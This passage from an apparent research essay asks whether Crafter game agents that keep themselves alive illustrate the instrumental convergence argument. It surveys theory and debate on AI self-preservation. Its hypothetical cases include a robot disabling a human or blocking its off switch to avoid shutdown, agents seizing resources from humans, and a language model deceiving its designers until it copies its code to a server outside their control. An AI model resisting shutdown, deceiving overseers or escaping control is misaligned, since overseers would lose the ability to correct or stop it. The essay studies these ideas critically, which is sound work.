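The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The rest is a reward of P(1 − γ) for each step before death. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 2 adds 0.02 per step and a penalty of 10 adds 0.1. Missing health subtracts at most 0.008 per step while the player lives, so an agent that can stay alive now gains by doing so. Under the larger penalty, about ten steps of survival give as much reward as an achievement.

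The penalty solves the practical problem, but it means the experimenters are rewarding survival itself, even when the agent has nothing left to collect. The long lives of the CrafterDojo experts are therefore weak evidence that agents learn to value survival as a means to other rewards.

### "Depression" and "suicide"

Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative predicted value "depressed states" and title their account of the lava endings "Depression causes Suicide". They write that the agent "chose to take the coward's way out". Later they compare the agent with the prisoners the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl described in *Man's Search for Meaning*, and conclude that more capable agents will need a deeper meaning in their existence.

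A negative value estimate is a prediction about one state and can turn positive as soon as a diamond comes into view, so it has little in common with depression. The experiments did not measure anything like mood or suffering. "Suicide" is an established technical term in this field. Martin and colleagues use it for an ideal agent taking an action that leads to certain death. The term is misleading for a Crafter agent, because the policy continues into the next episode. "Coward" implies fear, and the study offers no evidence of that.

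The experiments also don't establish the causal claim in the heading. Only the policy chooses actions during play, so a negative estimate from the critic can't directly make the player step into lava. A lack of reward within reach could cause both the estimate and the step.

In their appendix, Naderi and colleagues use the term "self-termination", which is better but still suggests that the agent aims to end the episode. It would be more neutral to say that the agent often enters lava when its predicted return is zero or less, where zero is the value of a terminated episode. This wording leaves open how many of the endings were accidents, and it directs attention to the reward, which the designers can change, rather than to a supposed state of mind.

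### Survival depends on the reward still to come

The agent that ended 69% of its episodes in lava also had a critic that usually valued water most when the player was thirsty and in poor health. These results are compatible if the agent learns to drink because drinking protects future reward. Once the agent expects little reward, or expects losses, drinking no longer serves that purpose. Martin and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme case, in which agents receive only negative rewards.

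A general tendency to stay alive should have persisted after the achievements ran out. If this agent had one, it evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent most of the lava endings. Some of those endings may have been accidents, but that weakens the conclusion only partly, since an agent with such a tendency would also have been careful around lava late in the episode.

The amount of reward remaining also matters. A longer list of achievements, a reward the agent could earn repeatedly, or a discount factor of 0.997 should each keep the agent alive longer, even with no penalty for death. The discount factor would be the simplest to test because changing it leaves the game and its rewards unchanged.

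## What the instrumental convergence argument says about self-preservation

The instrumental convergence argument treats survival as a means to other ends, as does the explanation of the lava endings. It concerns AI systems far more capable than a game agent. Writers have used it to support claims ranging from the mild one that survival is useful to the prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity.

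### Five premises

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one to protect themselves from harm. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example, from a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose goal is to play chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it can no longer play. Allowing that would serve its goal very badly, so the robot will try to prevent it.

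Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and self-preservation is first on Bostrom's list of such means. Even an agent that does not value survival for its own sake would, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", care about it to some degree because surviving helps it achieve its goals.

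Neither author numbers the steps, but the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. Staying in operation raises the chance of achieving that goal.
3. The agent can recognise this.
4. The agent can do something about it.
5. All this holds for most goals an agent might have and most situations it might face.

If they are all true, most capable agents will tend to keep themselves running unless something counteracts the tendency.

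The argument depends on what kind of goal a system has. Omohundro applies it to any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its internal design. But an essay published by Human Progress points out that no chess engine resists when somebody unplugs it just before checkmate. The engine's goal covers one game, or even one move, and its only options are chess moves. Omohundro's robot must therefore be a different kind of system, with a goal about how much chess gets played in the world and options beyond moving pieces. The argument is also harder to apply to trained agents, because a network that earns a lot of reward need not have reward, or anything else, as a goal.

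The premise that survival helps has clear exceptions. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers such "perverse" goals irrelevant to most real systems. Martin and colleagues' ideal agents with only negative rewards are another exception. In a less exotic exception from Bostrom, software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. For such agents, he considers keeping the goal unchanged more fundamental than keeping a particular machine switched on.

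Omohundro and Bostrom seem to differ on whether an agent has to recognise that survival serves its goals. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more often, and so to be easier to predict in this respect. Omohundro applies the same logic to insect hives and bacteria, which presumably don't reason about death at all. Their self-preserving behaviour evolved, much as a Crafter agent trained with PPO can learn to drink after many deaths from thirst without ever predicting one. But these processes can only prepare an agent for dangers like those already encountered, while an agent that reasons about its own survival could also avoid new kinds of danger.

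The agent also needs an action that affects whether it survives, and the action's drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. This premise caused much of the disagreement in the best-known public debate about instrumental convergence.

### Fetching the coffee

In 2019, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In animals, they wrote, that drive comes from an evolved survival instinct, and AI never had to evolve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in the comments under LeCun's post about the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments.

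Russell's counterexample is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off while it is on its way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human switches the robot off is 5%. The table adds a third action and a penalty, both of which came up later in the debate.

| What the robot does | Chance of coffee | Value | Value if disabling the human costs 0.2 |
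|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the human | 100% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Blocks its own off switch | 100% | 1 | 1 |

With only the first two actions and no penalty, the best policy is to disable the human, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct, hatred or a desire for power. Russell says that this is the best policy however small the chance of a switch-off, which is true if pressing the button loses the robot no reward. If pressing it takes one step and the robot discounts later rewards, doing so is worthwhile only when the chance of a switch-off is greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. That threshold is 1% when γ is 0.99 and 0.3% when γ is 0.997.

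The example refutes the claim that designers would have to build in a survival drive. Evolution is one way to get such a drive, but not the only one. LeCun's replies mostly concern what happens once an agent has the drive.

One correct reply to Russell's problem is that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, since it then has nothing left to gain by staying on. Bostrom had already discussed a similarly limited goal, making exactly 32 paperclips. An agent that is never completely certain of its success could keep checking the paperclips forever, as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. That gives the agent only a very weak reason to stay on, which almost any downside would outweigh.

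LeCun also argued that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In the table, any penalty above 0.05 stops the robot from disabling the human, but the robot then blocks its own off switch, which works just as well and carries no penalty. Zador had suggested a similar tactic, a forcefield around the switch, to show that an all-powerful robot would have many alternatives to killing people. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

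The Human Progress essay proposes a broader safeguard that sets the robot's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way. This would make leaving the human alone the best of the three actions. Designers can easily list which of three actions count as resistance, but a robot with millions of possible plans could resist in ways they had not listed or couldn't detect.

Zador's main objection was that attacking people is dangerous for the robot. If disabling the human carries more than a 5% chance of retaliation that keeps the robot from getting the coffee, the robot does better to leave the human alone. Russell answered that this changes the problem, and that his claim was only about the problem as stated. Both were right, since Russell had shown that self-preservation can arise from an unrelated goal, while Zador was disputing how often it would lead to violence. Zador estimated that killing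 everybody is optimal in close to 0% of scenarios.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". His evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate each other. But an instrumental reason can be as strong as the reward it protects. For a Crafter player about to die of thirst, the instrumental reason to drink is stronger than the health reward. "Less dependable" would be more accurate than "weaker", because instrumental drives disappear when there is no reward left to protect.

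By the end, the participants were mostly arguing about whether designers would get the objective right. LeCun cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, as an example of correcting a mistake. Russell took the same case as proof that companies do put wrong objectives into powerful systems. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. These arguments are about whether people will counteract the drive, which Omohundro's definition already allowed for. Nobody in the debate had a way to work out how many goals would make avoiding shutdown the best policy, which is needed to support the premise about most goals and situations.

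### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied a way to count. They fix the environment and ask which actions are optimal as the reward changes. A small example shows the idea:

```
            ┌──> OFF                 (no way out)
  START ────┤
            │           ┌──> A       (can stay)
            └──> ON ────┤
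                        └──> B       (can stay)
```

The agent moves once per step and receives the reward for its current state. OFF is a *terminal state*, meaning every action there leads back to it. If the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, the rewards in START and ON don't matter, because it passes through those states only once. It should go wherever the reward per step is highest.

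The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to OFF, A and B in six ways. OFF gets the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy avoids OFF. None of the six reward functions includes a reward for survival itself. The best policy avoids OFF in most cases because OFF is a single end state, while staying on gives access to two. If staying on gave access to 99 end states, the best policy would avoid OFF in 99% of cases.

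The general theorem uses the same reshuffling. It considers every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. Among the resulting functions, those that favour ending up in a given terminal state never outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere. If the agent has at least three places where it could stay for good, then for some original reward functions, more of the reshuffled versions favour ending up elsewhere. This is what it means to say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

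Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the game's rules but drop its score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on that final screen forever, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. The optimal policy for most reward functions therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions don't resemble Pac-Man's real score.

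They also define a state's *power* as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, a reward the agent can no longer affect, and V\* is the value of the best policy from s. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and ON has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In this sense, an agent seeks power by staying on rather than switching off. However, the action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward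 functions.

The theorem supports the premises that survival is useful and that this holds for most goals. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe. It therefore takes for granted that the agent recognises and uses the advantages of survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and an agent can't benefit from options it can't find. In one of their examples, a state offers three destinations, but reaching two of them requires picking the one right action from an astronomically large number. An agent that learns by trial and error would do better in a state with two destinations that are easy to find. Krakovna and Kramár have since extended this line of work to trained agents.

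The theorem also counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The shuffling includes OFF, so OFF can have the highest reward of any state, whereas in Crafter the reward after death is always zero. Most reward assignments can still favour survival under that rule. Suppose that OFF always has a reward of 0 and that each place where a living agent could stay is independently equally likely to have a positive or a negative reward. OFF is then the best choice only if all of those places have negative rewards, which happens a quarter of the time with two places and about once in a thousand with ten.

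The remaining assumption is about discounting. The result about terminal states holds for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. An agent with a discount factor near 0 looks only at the next reward. In the diagram, it would compare OFF with ON and choose OFF about half the time. Turner and colleagues give a version of the result for every discount factor, but it requires the parts of the environment that the agent chooses between to match much more closely.

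### A more limited defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) drops the assumption that an agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards. Its agents move through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, choosing whatever gives the highest expected utility. A strategy produces a *lottery*, a list of the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An agent has more power in one position than in another if more lotteries are available to it in the first.

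Tarsney assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants. The agent's utilities come from a random process that favours no particular outcome and allows any set of preferences in which the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

Death leaves an agent with only one lottery, namely whatever happens without it. The agent could get about the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, and it would usually have others to choose from too. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose survival over death. If the extra lotteries extend in every direction around the one that death would give, so that the agent could make any outcome at least slightly more likely, then it is practically certain to choose survival. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to survive.

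The argument's weak point is its assumption that a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Tarsney calls this a modest idealisation, which is accurate for the coffee robot. But the assumption is false for a Craftax-Classic player with no water nearby, because the player keeps losing health reward while it stands still.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent must either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

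| Agent's preferences | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome (0), the rest good (1) | 1 | 0.83 |
| One good outcome (1), the rest bad (0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent's choice between the two kinds of control depends on whether avoiding bad outcomes or reaching good ones matters more for its goals. Neither kind is always more powerful, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice.

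This divides the premise about most goals and situations into two cases. When an agent chooses only between surviving and dying, most goals favour survival. In most real situations something else is also at stake, and the argument then often gives no prediction. Tarsney expects the argument to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It would be much less informative about an agent living among many others of similar strength.

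Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow also gives an agent random desires, and finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving those desires and keeping more choices open, but not towards survival itself. Tarsney derives the bias towards survival from the assumption that a living agent has more options than a dead one, so their disagreement about survival is largely over whether to describe it as a way of keeping choices open.

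### Are an agent's goals anything like random?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that results like these are little help in predicting what actual AI systems will do. Two of the objections are to the counting itself.

In one thought experiment, the designers replace the shutdown state, OFF, with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the only other states are A and B, a random assignment of rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland about 98% of the time. By the same reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance, most agents would enter Dreamland. Either that prediction is right and the danger is easy to remove, or agents would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good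 guide to how they would treat shutdown.

The second possibility is more convincing. A chess robot has no reason to value one way of counting sheep above another, so it would give all 100 states the same low reward. This weakens the theorem as evidence about real agents. It doesn't affect Omohundro's original argument, because the robot doesn't play chess in Dreamland and so still has a reason to stay out.

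Thorstad also objects that we can't learn anything about an agent from reshuffled rewards it doesn't have. An agent that assigns 3 to OFF, 2 to A and 1 to B will switch itself off. Most reshufflings of its rewards would lead it to stay on, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with a person who would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. Somebody could have the opposite values, but people don't acquire values at random from their upbringing.

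The objection is sound but limited. The theorem describes what to expect from an agent when we know nothing about its goals, and training gives us some information about them. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of future AI systems will be close to random. The remaining dispute is about how reliably training produces the intended goals.

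Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad interpretation of its instructions when asked about one, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do while pursuing a goal on its own.

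### From useful to catastrophic

In the talk on *The Basic AI Drives*, which lasted about ten minutes, Omohundro went from a robot that can't play chess when it is off to one that breaks into other machines, steals resources and behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". That covers several claims, and each needs more support than the one before. Thorstad separates the usefulness of a means, its pursuit, and its pursuit to a catastrophic degree. It helps to add a further claim between the last two, about harm to others:

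| Claim | What it would mean for the coffee robot |
|---|---|
| Survival is useful | It is more likely to deliver the coffee if it stays on |
| The agent pursues survival | It takes a longer route to avoid the human |
| It does so at others' expense | It disables the human |
| The result is catastrophic | Machines like it permanently disempower humanity |

The evidence that self-preservation is useful to agents is strong. The claim assumes only that an agent has a goal and that staying on helps achieve it, and both the theorem of Turner and colleagues and Tarsney's propositions suggest that staying on helps with most goals.

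To predict that an agent will pursue survival, we also have to assume that it can act to survive, that it either recognises the advantage of surviving or has been trained to behave as if it did, and that its other goals don't outweigh that advantage. Thorstad gives the example of money, which is useful for almost everything. Most people work for money, but very few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

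An agent can pursue survival without harming anybody. In Tarsney's sense, an agent can have power without taking it from another. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. The coffee robot is in this position because a human who switches it off stops it from fetching the coffee.

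Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model the step from self-interest to harm more directly. They divide the world into regions and give an agent resources that it can spend in any of them. Extra resources only add to the agent's available actions, so they never make it worse off. If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live, and can extract resources there that at least replace those it spends, doing so can't reduce its utility. It increases the agent's utility whenever the resources are useful elsewhere. In their model, the agent trades and cooperates only while this gains it more than taking the resources by force.

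The conclusion depends on the agent being indifferent to the human region and powerful enough to take what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that some concern for the region may not be enough to protect it. But an agent would leave the region alone if it were averse enough to harming people or, as Zador said of the coffee robot, if it expected effective resistance.

A catastrophe would also require the agent to succeed on an enormous scale. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence with the goal of calculating digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible", to eliminate potential threats. Whether it could eliminate them depends on its power relative to everybody else, which is outside the scope of the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad adds that the agent would have to care so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment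 of humanity in pursuit of its goals.

Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns whether an agent avoids a terminal state, which it can do without taking anything from anyone. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with a discount factor near 1 will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

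## Does survival in these games fit the argument or reflect the design?

Like Omohundro's chess robot, a Crafter agent that keeps going back to the lake can do its job only while it is still running. The agents may therefore be a small working example of instrumental convergence, or they may simply be doing what Hafner built the game to make them do. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because much of what people could mean by "it only reflects the design" is compatible with the argument.

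### The case for resemblance

Crafter rewards drinking directly only the first time, though changes in health also affect the reward. Agents still learn to drink many times in a long episode, without anyone programming them to. In the earlier worked example, with a discount factor of 0.997, most of the tenth drink's value came from the other rewards the agent could earn by living longer.

An agent needs water whether it is rewarded for finding diamonds, growing plants or exploring distant parts of the map. Turner and colleagues illustrate this convergence with Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps an agent both to complete the game and to satisfy curiosity. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) expect an agent with some objective in an open-ended game to avoid ending the game, since it can't affect its reward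 afterwards.

The lava endings suggest that the tendency also fades when the argument says it should, once the agent has little left to gain.

### The case for design

Hafner made survival one of the challenges in Crafter and anticipated in some detail how agents would behave as a result. To live long, an agent has to remember where the lakes and open grasslands are, and repeatedly find food and fight off monsters. Agents that learn to do this are doing what Hafner designed Crafter to test.

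The game also helps the agents a lot. The screen shows the water level, and the first drink earns a reward of +1. That reward may influence later drinks too, because it teaches an untrained agent to use lakes. Without it, the agent would have to discover drinking by accident and then connect it with a death hundreds of steps later.

A more serious objection is that Hafner built Crafter so that players couldn't survive by doing nothing, after noticing that they often could in earlier games. Bostrom's thesis is that survival is useful in a wide range of situations, but Hafner did not sample situations to find out how often this is true. Finding that agents look after themselves in Crafter therefore gives no information about how common such worlds are.

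### Three claims in one objection

"It only reflects the design" can mean that the game rewards the behaviour directly, that the behaviour is the only way to get other rewards, or that it would disappear in a world built differently. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and some weaken the argument more than others.

Direct reward explains the first drink and part of the later ones, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it accounts for most of the tenth drink's value. It may also explain some of the best survival results on record, since the CrafterDojo experts received a large penalty for dying and ForageWorld rewards its agents for keeping their levels up. The published experiments don't rule out this rival explanation.

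The claim that survival is the only route to reward is partly false. A player can live for about 340 steps without drinking, and in one episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, their agent had almost every achievement except the diamond before then. A fast agent could therefore collect most of the list without drinking, and an agent rewarded only for its first piece of wood would have even less need for water. Self-maintenance in Crafter serves long tasks, so the claim that it serves almost any task is too strong.

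The claim is true for long tasks, but it isn't an objection, because being necessary for other rewards is one way of having instrumental value. Russell uses his coffee robot to make this point, since it can't deliver anything while it is switched off. The claim does show that Crafter is an easy case, because a thirsty player must drink or die. A harder test would make water merely helpful, for instance by slowing thirsty players down instead of killing them.

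The last claim, that the behaviour would disappear in a different world, has the best support. Minecraft has no thirst, so its players don't need to drink. The worked examples also showed that a small penalty on every step can make death the better choice in an otherwise unchanged game. But Turner and colleagues would agree that the tendency depends on the world. Their proofs rely on symmetries that they say arise in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed.

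The argument requires a weaker kind of independence from the design. Agents in other worlds don't have to drink, as long as they find other ways to avoid being stopped when being stopped would reduce their reward. Crafter supports the argument's claim about learning, that agents can learn how to survive through ordinary training in worlds where survival increases reward. It can't support the claim about how common such worlds are.

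### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The instrumental convergence argument predicts more than a long life. The table sets the tendency it describes beside what agents do in Crafter.

| | Predicted self-preservation | Survival in Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the goal | stops when the agent has nothing left to gain | seems to weaken when little reward is left |
| Origin | foresight, or a process that selects for survival | training on many deaths |
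| Main threat | people who can switch the system off | thirst, monsters and lava |
| What people want | possibly for the system to stop | for the player to stay alive |
| Reach | as far as the goal extends | one episode |

The first row is the best match, but the evidence for it is thin. The lava endings come mainly from one training run, and the agents Hafner trained without the game's reward drank but hardly ever ate.

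Dying of thirst and being switched off can be represented the same way mathematically. Gunter and colleagues define shutdown as a set of states that an agent can't leave once it has entered them, and they note that the death-state in Martin and colleagues' work fits this definition. But an agent can respond to the two threats in different ways. A zombie follows fixed rules, so an agent can fight it or hide from it but gains nothing by misleading it about its intentions. An agent that people might switch off can mislead them, as in Gunter and colleagues' example of a language model that produces exactly what its designers want to see until it can copy its code to a server they don't control. Crafter's 17 actions don't let an agent deceive people or copy its code.

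An agent that eats and drinks in Crafter is also doing what the experimenters want, so its survival doesn't conflict with anyone's wishes. Gunter and colleagues call avoiding the end of a game harmless, but warn that the same incentives could lead a deployed agent to resist people who try to shut it down. The clearest conflict in the Crafter experiments was the opposite one, in which the agent walked into lava when the researchers wanted it to keep playing.

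A Crafter episode can also end at the time limit, which the agent cannot delay, so training has no resistance to reinforce. Suppose that Crafter showed the time left and contained an hourglass that added 1,000 steps when the player touched it. The agent's incentive to resist the time limit would then depend on how the training code set the flag c when time ran out. If c were set to 0, an agent with reward still to collect would have a reason to touch the hourglass. If c stayed at 1, extra time would be worth nothing, because the critic would already count the reward beyond the limit.

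Training gives the agent even less reason to protect its network. Unlike a death in the game, deletion of the network by the experimenters would end the policy permanently, but that possibility never affects any reward in training.

### Habit or goal?

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by changing what the actions lead to. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes an action as goal-directed if it responds to changes both in whether it causes its outcome and in what that outcome is worth. If a rat presses a lever in order to get food, it should press less once the lever stops delivering food, and also once it has learned, away from the lever, that the food makes it ill. A rat with a strong habit may keep pressing.

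Researchers often link habits to model-free learning, such as PPO, and goal-directed action to planning with a model of the world. DreamerV3 falls somewhere between the two, since it uses its world model to train the policy but doesn't plan with it before acting.

By Balleine and Dezfouli's standard, the water test described earlier doesn't show that drinking is goal-directed. The critic assigned water a higher value when the player's water level was low, but a habit can also depend on need if a low level triggers it. The agent experienced both high and low water levels throughout training, so it could learn a separate response to each. The effect of a drink and the consequences of dying never changed.

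The high estimates that Naderi and colleagues found for diamonds within the player's reach have the same limitation. The critic had evidently learned when a diamond is worth something, but under rules that held in every training episode, and a test for goals has to change one of those rules.

Balleine and Dezfouli also warn against treating every failure as a habit. A person who keeps performing a pointless action may be confused, may have forgotten what has changed, or may have trouble connecting what they know with what they want. Researchers need positive evidence to show that an action is a habit.

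### Inferring motives from behaviour

Even a goal-directed agent need not have reward as its goal. Turner (2022), who also led the work on optimal policies and power, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations but does not necessarily become what the agent pursues. If a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, the agent may come to pursue tidying, and it would then have no reason to seize the button. The essay deals mainly with model-free methods such as PPO.

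Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it also selects for anything that reliably comes with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, an agent trained to reach the goal is equally trained to reach red objects. In Crafter, drinking when the water level is low prolongs life, leads to more reward and raises a number on the screen. A policy that avoids death and one that merely heads for blue squares when that number is low could behave almost identically during training.

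Turner's argument makes it hard to infer from regular drinking that the agent wants future reward or wants to live. "The agent drinks because later rewards depend on it" is a reasonable account of how training produced the behaviour, but it doesn't describe anything the policy represents or wants.

Other researchers dispute how far Turner's argument goes. Paul Christiano replied under the essay that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. Richard Ngo pointed out that an agent may learn some other goal first if it explores only part of what it could do. According to a later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Christiano's reply seems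 weaker for Crafter than for more capable systems, because a Crafter agent's observations don't include the reward and nothing suggests it understands its own training.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader warning about motives. It compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and the story became famous as evidence of language. But Washoe's researchers had no estimate of how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs.

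Research on Crafter also has striking examples like "water bird". An agent pictured behind a stone wall at night may place stones around itself at other times too. Researchers should count how often it walls itself in by day, and whether it does so more when zombies are near. They also need a baseline, because random play did better than the trained agents at waking up rested.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise shutdown experiments that give a language model contradictory instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps answering, researchers may report that it tried to avoid shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless conflict. A model that has to recommend one dessert, but learns that another is better, might waver in the same way.

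Crafter agents avoid this problem because they receive no instructions. Those trained only by trial and error also avoid a second problem, which Schulz and Scheuber (2026) raise about psychiatric claims about machines in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A language model has read many descriptions of how people behave, so it can reproduce a human response without sharing the process behind it. None of the 43 studies they audited ruled this out. An agent that has never trained on text can't have learned to drink by reading about thirsty people. But agents that imitate recorded play, such as those in CrafterDojo, can copy a survival tactic without having learned what it is for.

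Identical behaviour can have different causes, and the difference may show only under well-chosen conditions. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock, by watching somebody else get one, or by hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only heard about the shock no longer reacted.

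An agent that blocks its off switch out of habit is as hard to stop in the moment as one that has a motive for doing so, but the cause affects when the behaviour will appear and what will end it. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar distinction between capability and propensity, which is an agent's tendency to do something without being told to. They accept that a capability for scheming creates a risk by itself, but think the risk is of a different order when the model also has the propensity.

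### One agent in three worlds

A thought experiment shows what the two readings predict. Researchers train the same kind of agent from scratch in three versions of Crafter. As in the strictest of the ablations proposed earlier, they reward only the 17 achievements that have nothing to do with survival. The versions differ in what happens when the player dies:

- **Final death:** the episode ends.
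- **Free respawn:** the player revives on the spot with full levels and loses nothing.
- **Paid death:** the episode ends and the agent gets a reward of 1.

| Why agents drink in ordinary Crafter | Final death | Free respawn | Paid death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking protects later reward | regular drinking | little drinking | little drinking, and a search for ways to die, once the bonus is worth more than continuing |
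| The game pays for drinking and health | little drinking | little drinking | little drinking |
| Agents tend to interact with lakes anyway | some drinking | about as much | about as much while the player lives |

The resemblance reading predicts the first row. The design reading predicts the second row if it means that the game rewards drinking directly. It also predicts the first row if it means that survival is the only route to reward, or that the behaviour depends on how the world works. The experiment could therefore show whether drinking depends on a direct reward, but for the other two senses of the design reading, no result would favour "instrumental" over "a product of the design".

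When dying earns a bonus, it is also possible to predict when the agent should die. Suppose again that the agent earns +1 every 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Just after a reward, continuing is worth about 0.58, so the agent should take the bonus of 1 and die. If the next reward is less than about 69 steps away, it does better to collect that reward first. With a discount factor of 0.997, continuing is worth about 2.9 just after a reward, so the agent should stay alive for as long as reward keeps coming at this rate. A general attachment to life would not make the choice depend in this way on the discount factor and the time to the next reward.

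Late in an episode, Craftax-Classic can already resemble the paid-death world, because an agent that expects a negative return gains by entering lava.

The results would depend heavily on whether the researchers trained a new agent in each world or moved a finished one between them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with a probability of

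0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 0.30, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a different environment but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its network no longer changes.

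On this view, the resemblance to instrumental convergence is mostly in the training process. Training reinforces drinking only in the final-death world, because drinking doesn't raise the agent's reward when respawning is free. A finished policy may just repeat the behaviour that training reinforced. An agent with memory can be an exception, because it can change its behaviour during play, as Mirror did in the lava lake.

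Suppose the researchers train one agent under final death, freeze its network and move it to the other two worlds. If it has no memory, it will go on drinking in both, because the game looks the same and the agent cannot detect that the rule has changed. Its drinking therefore would not show that it now drinks out of habit, or that it has come to value survival for its own sake.

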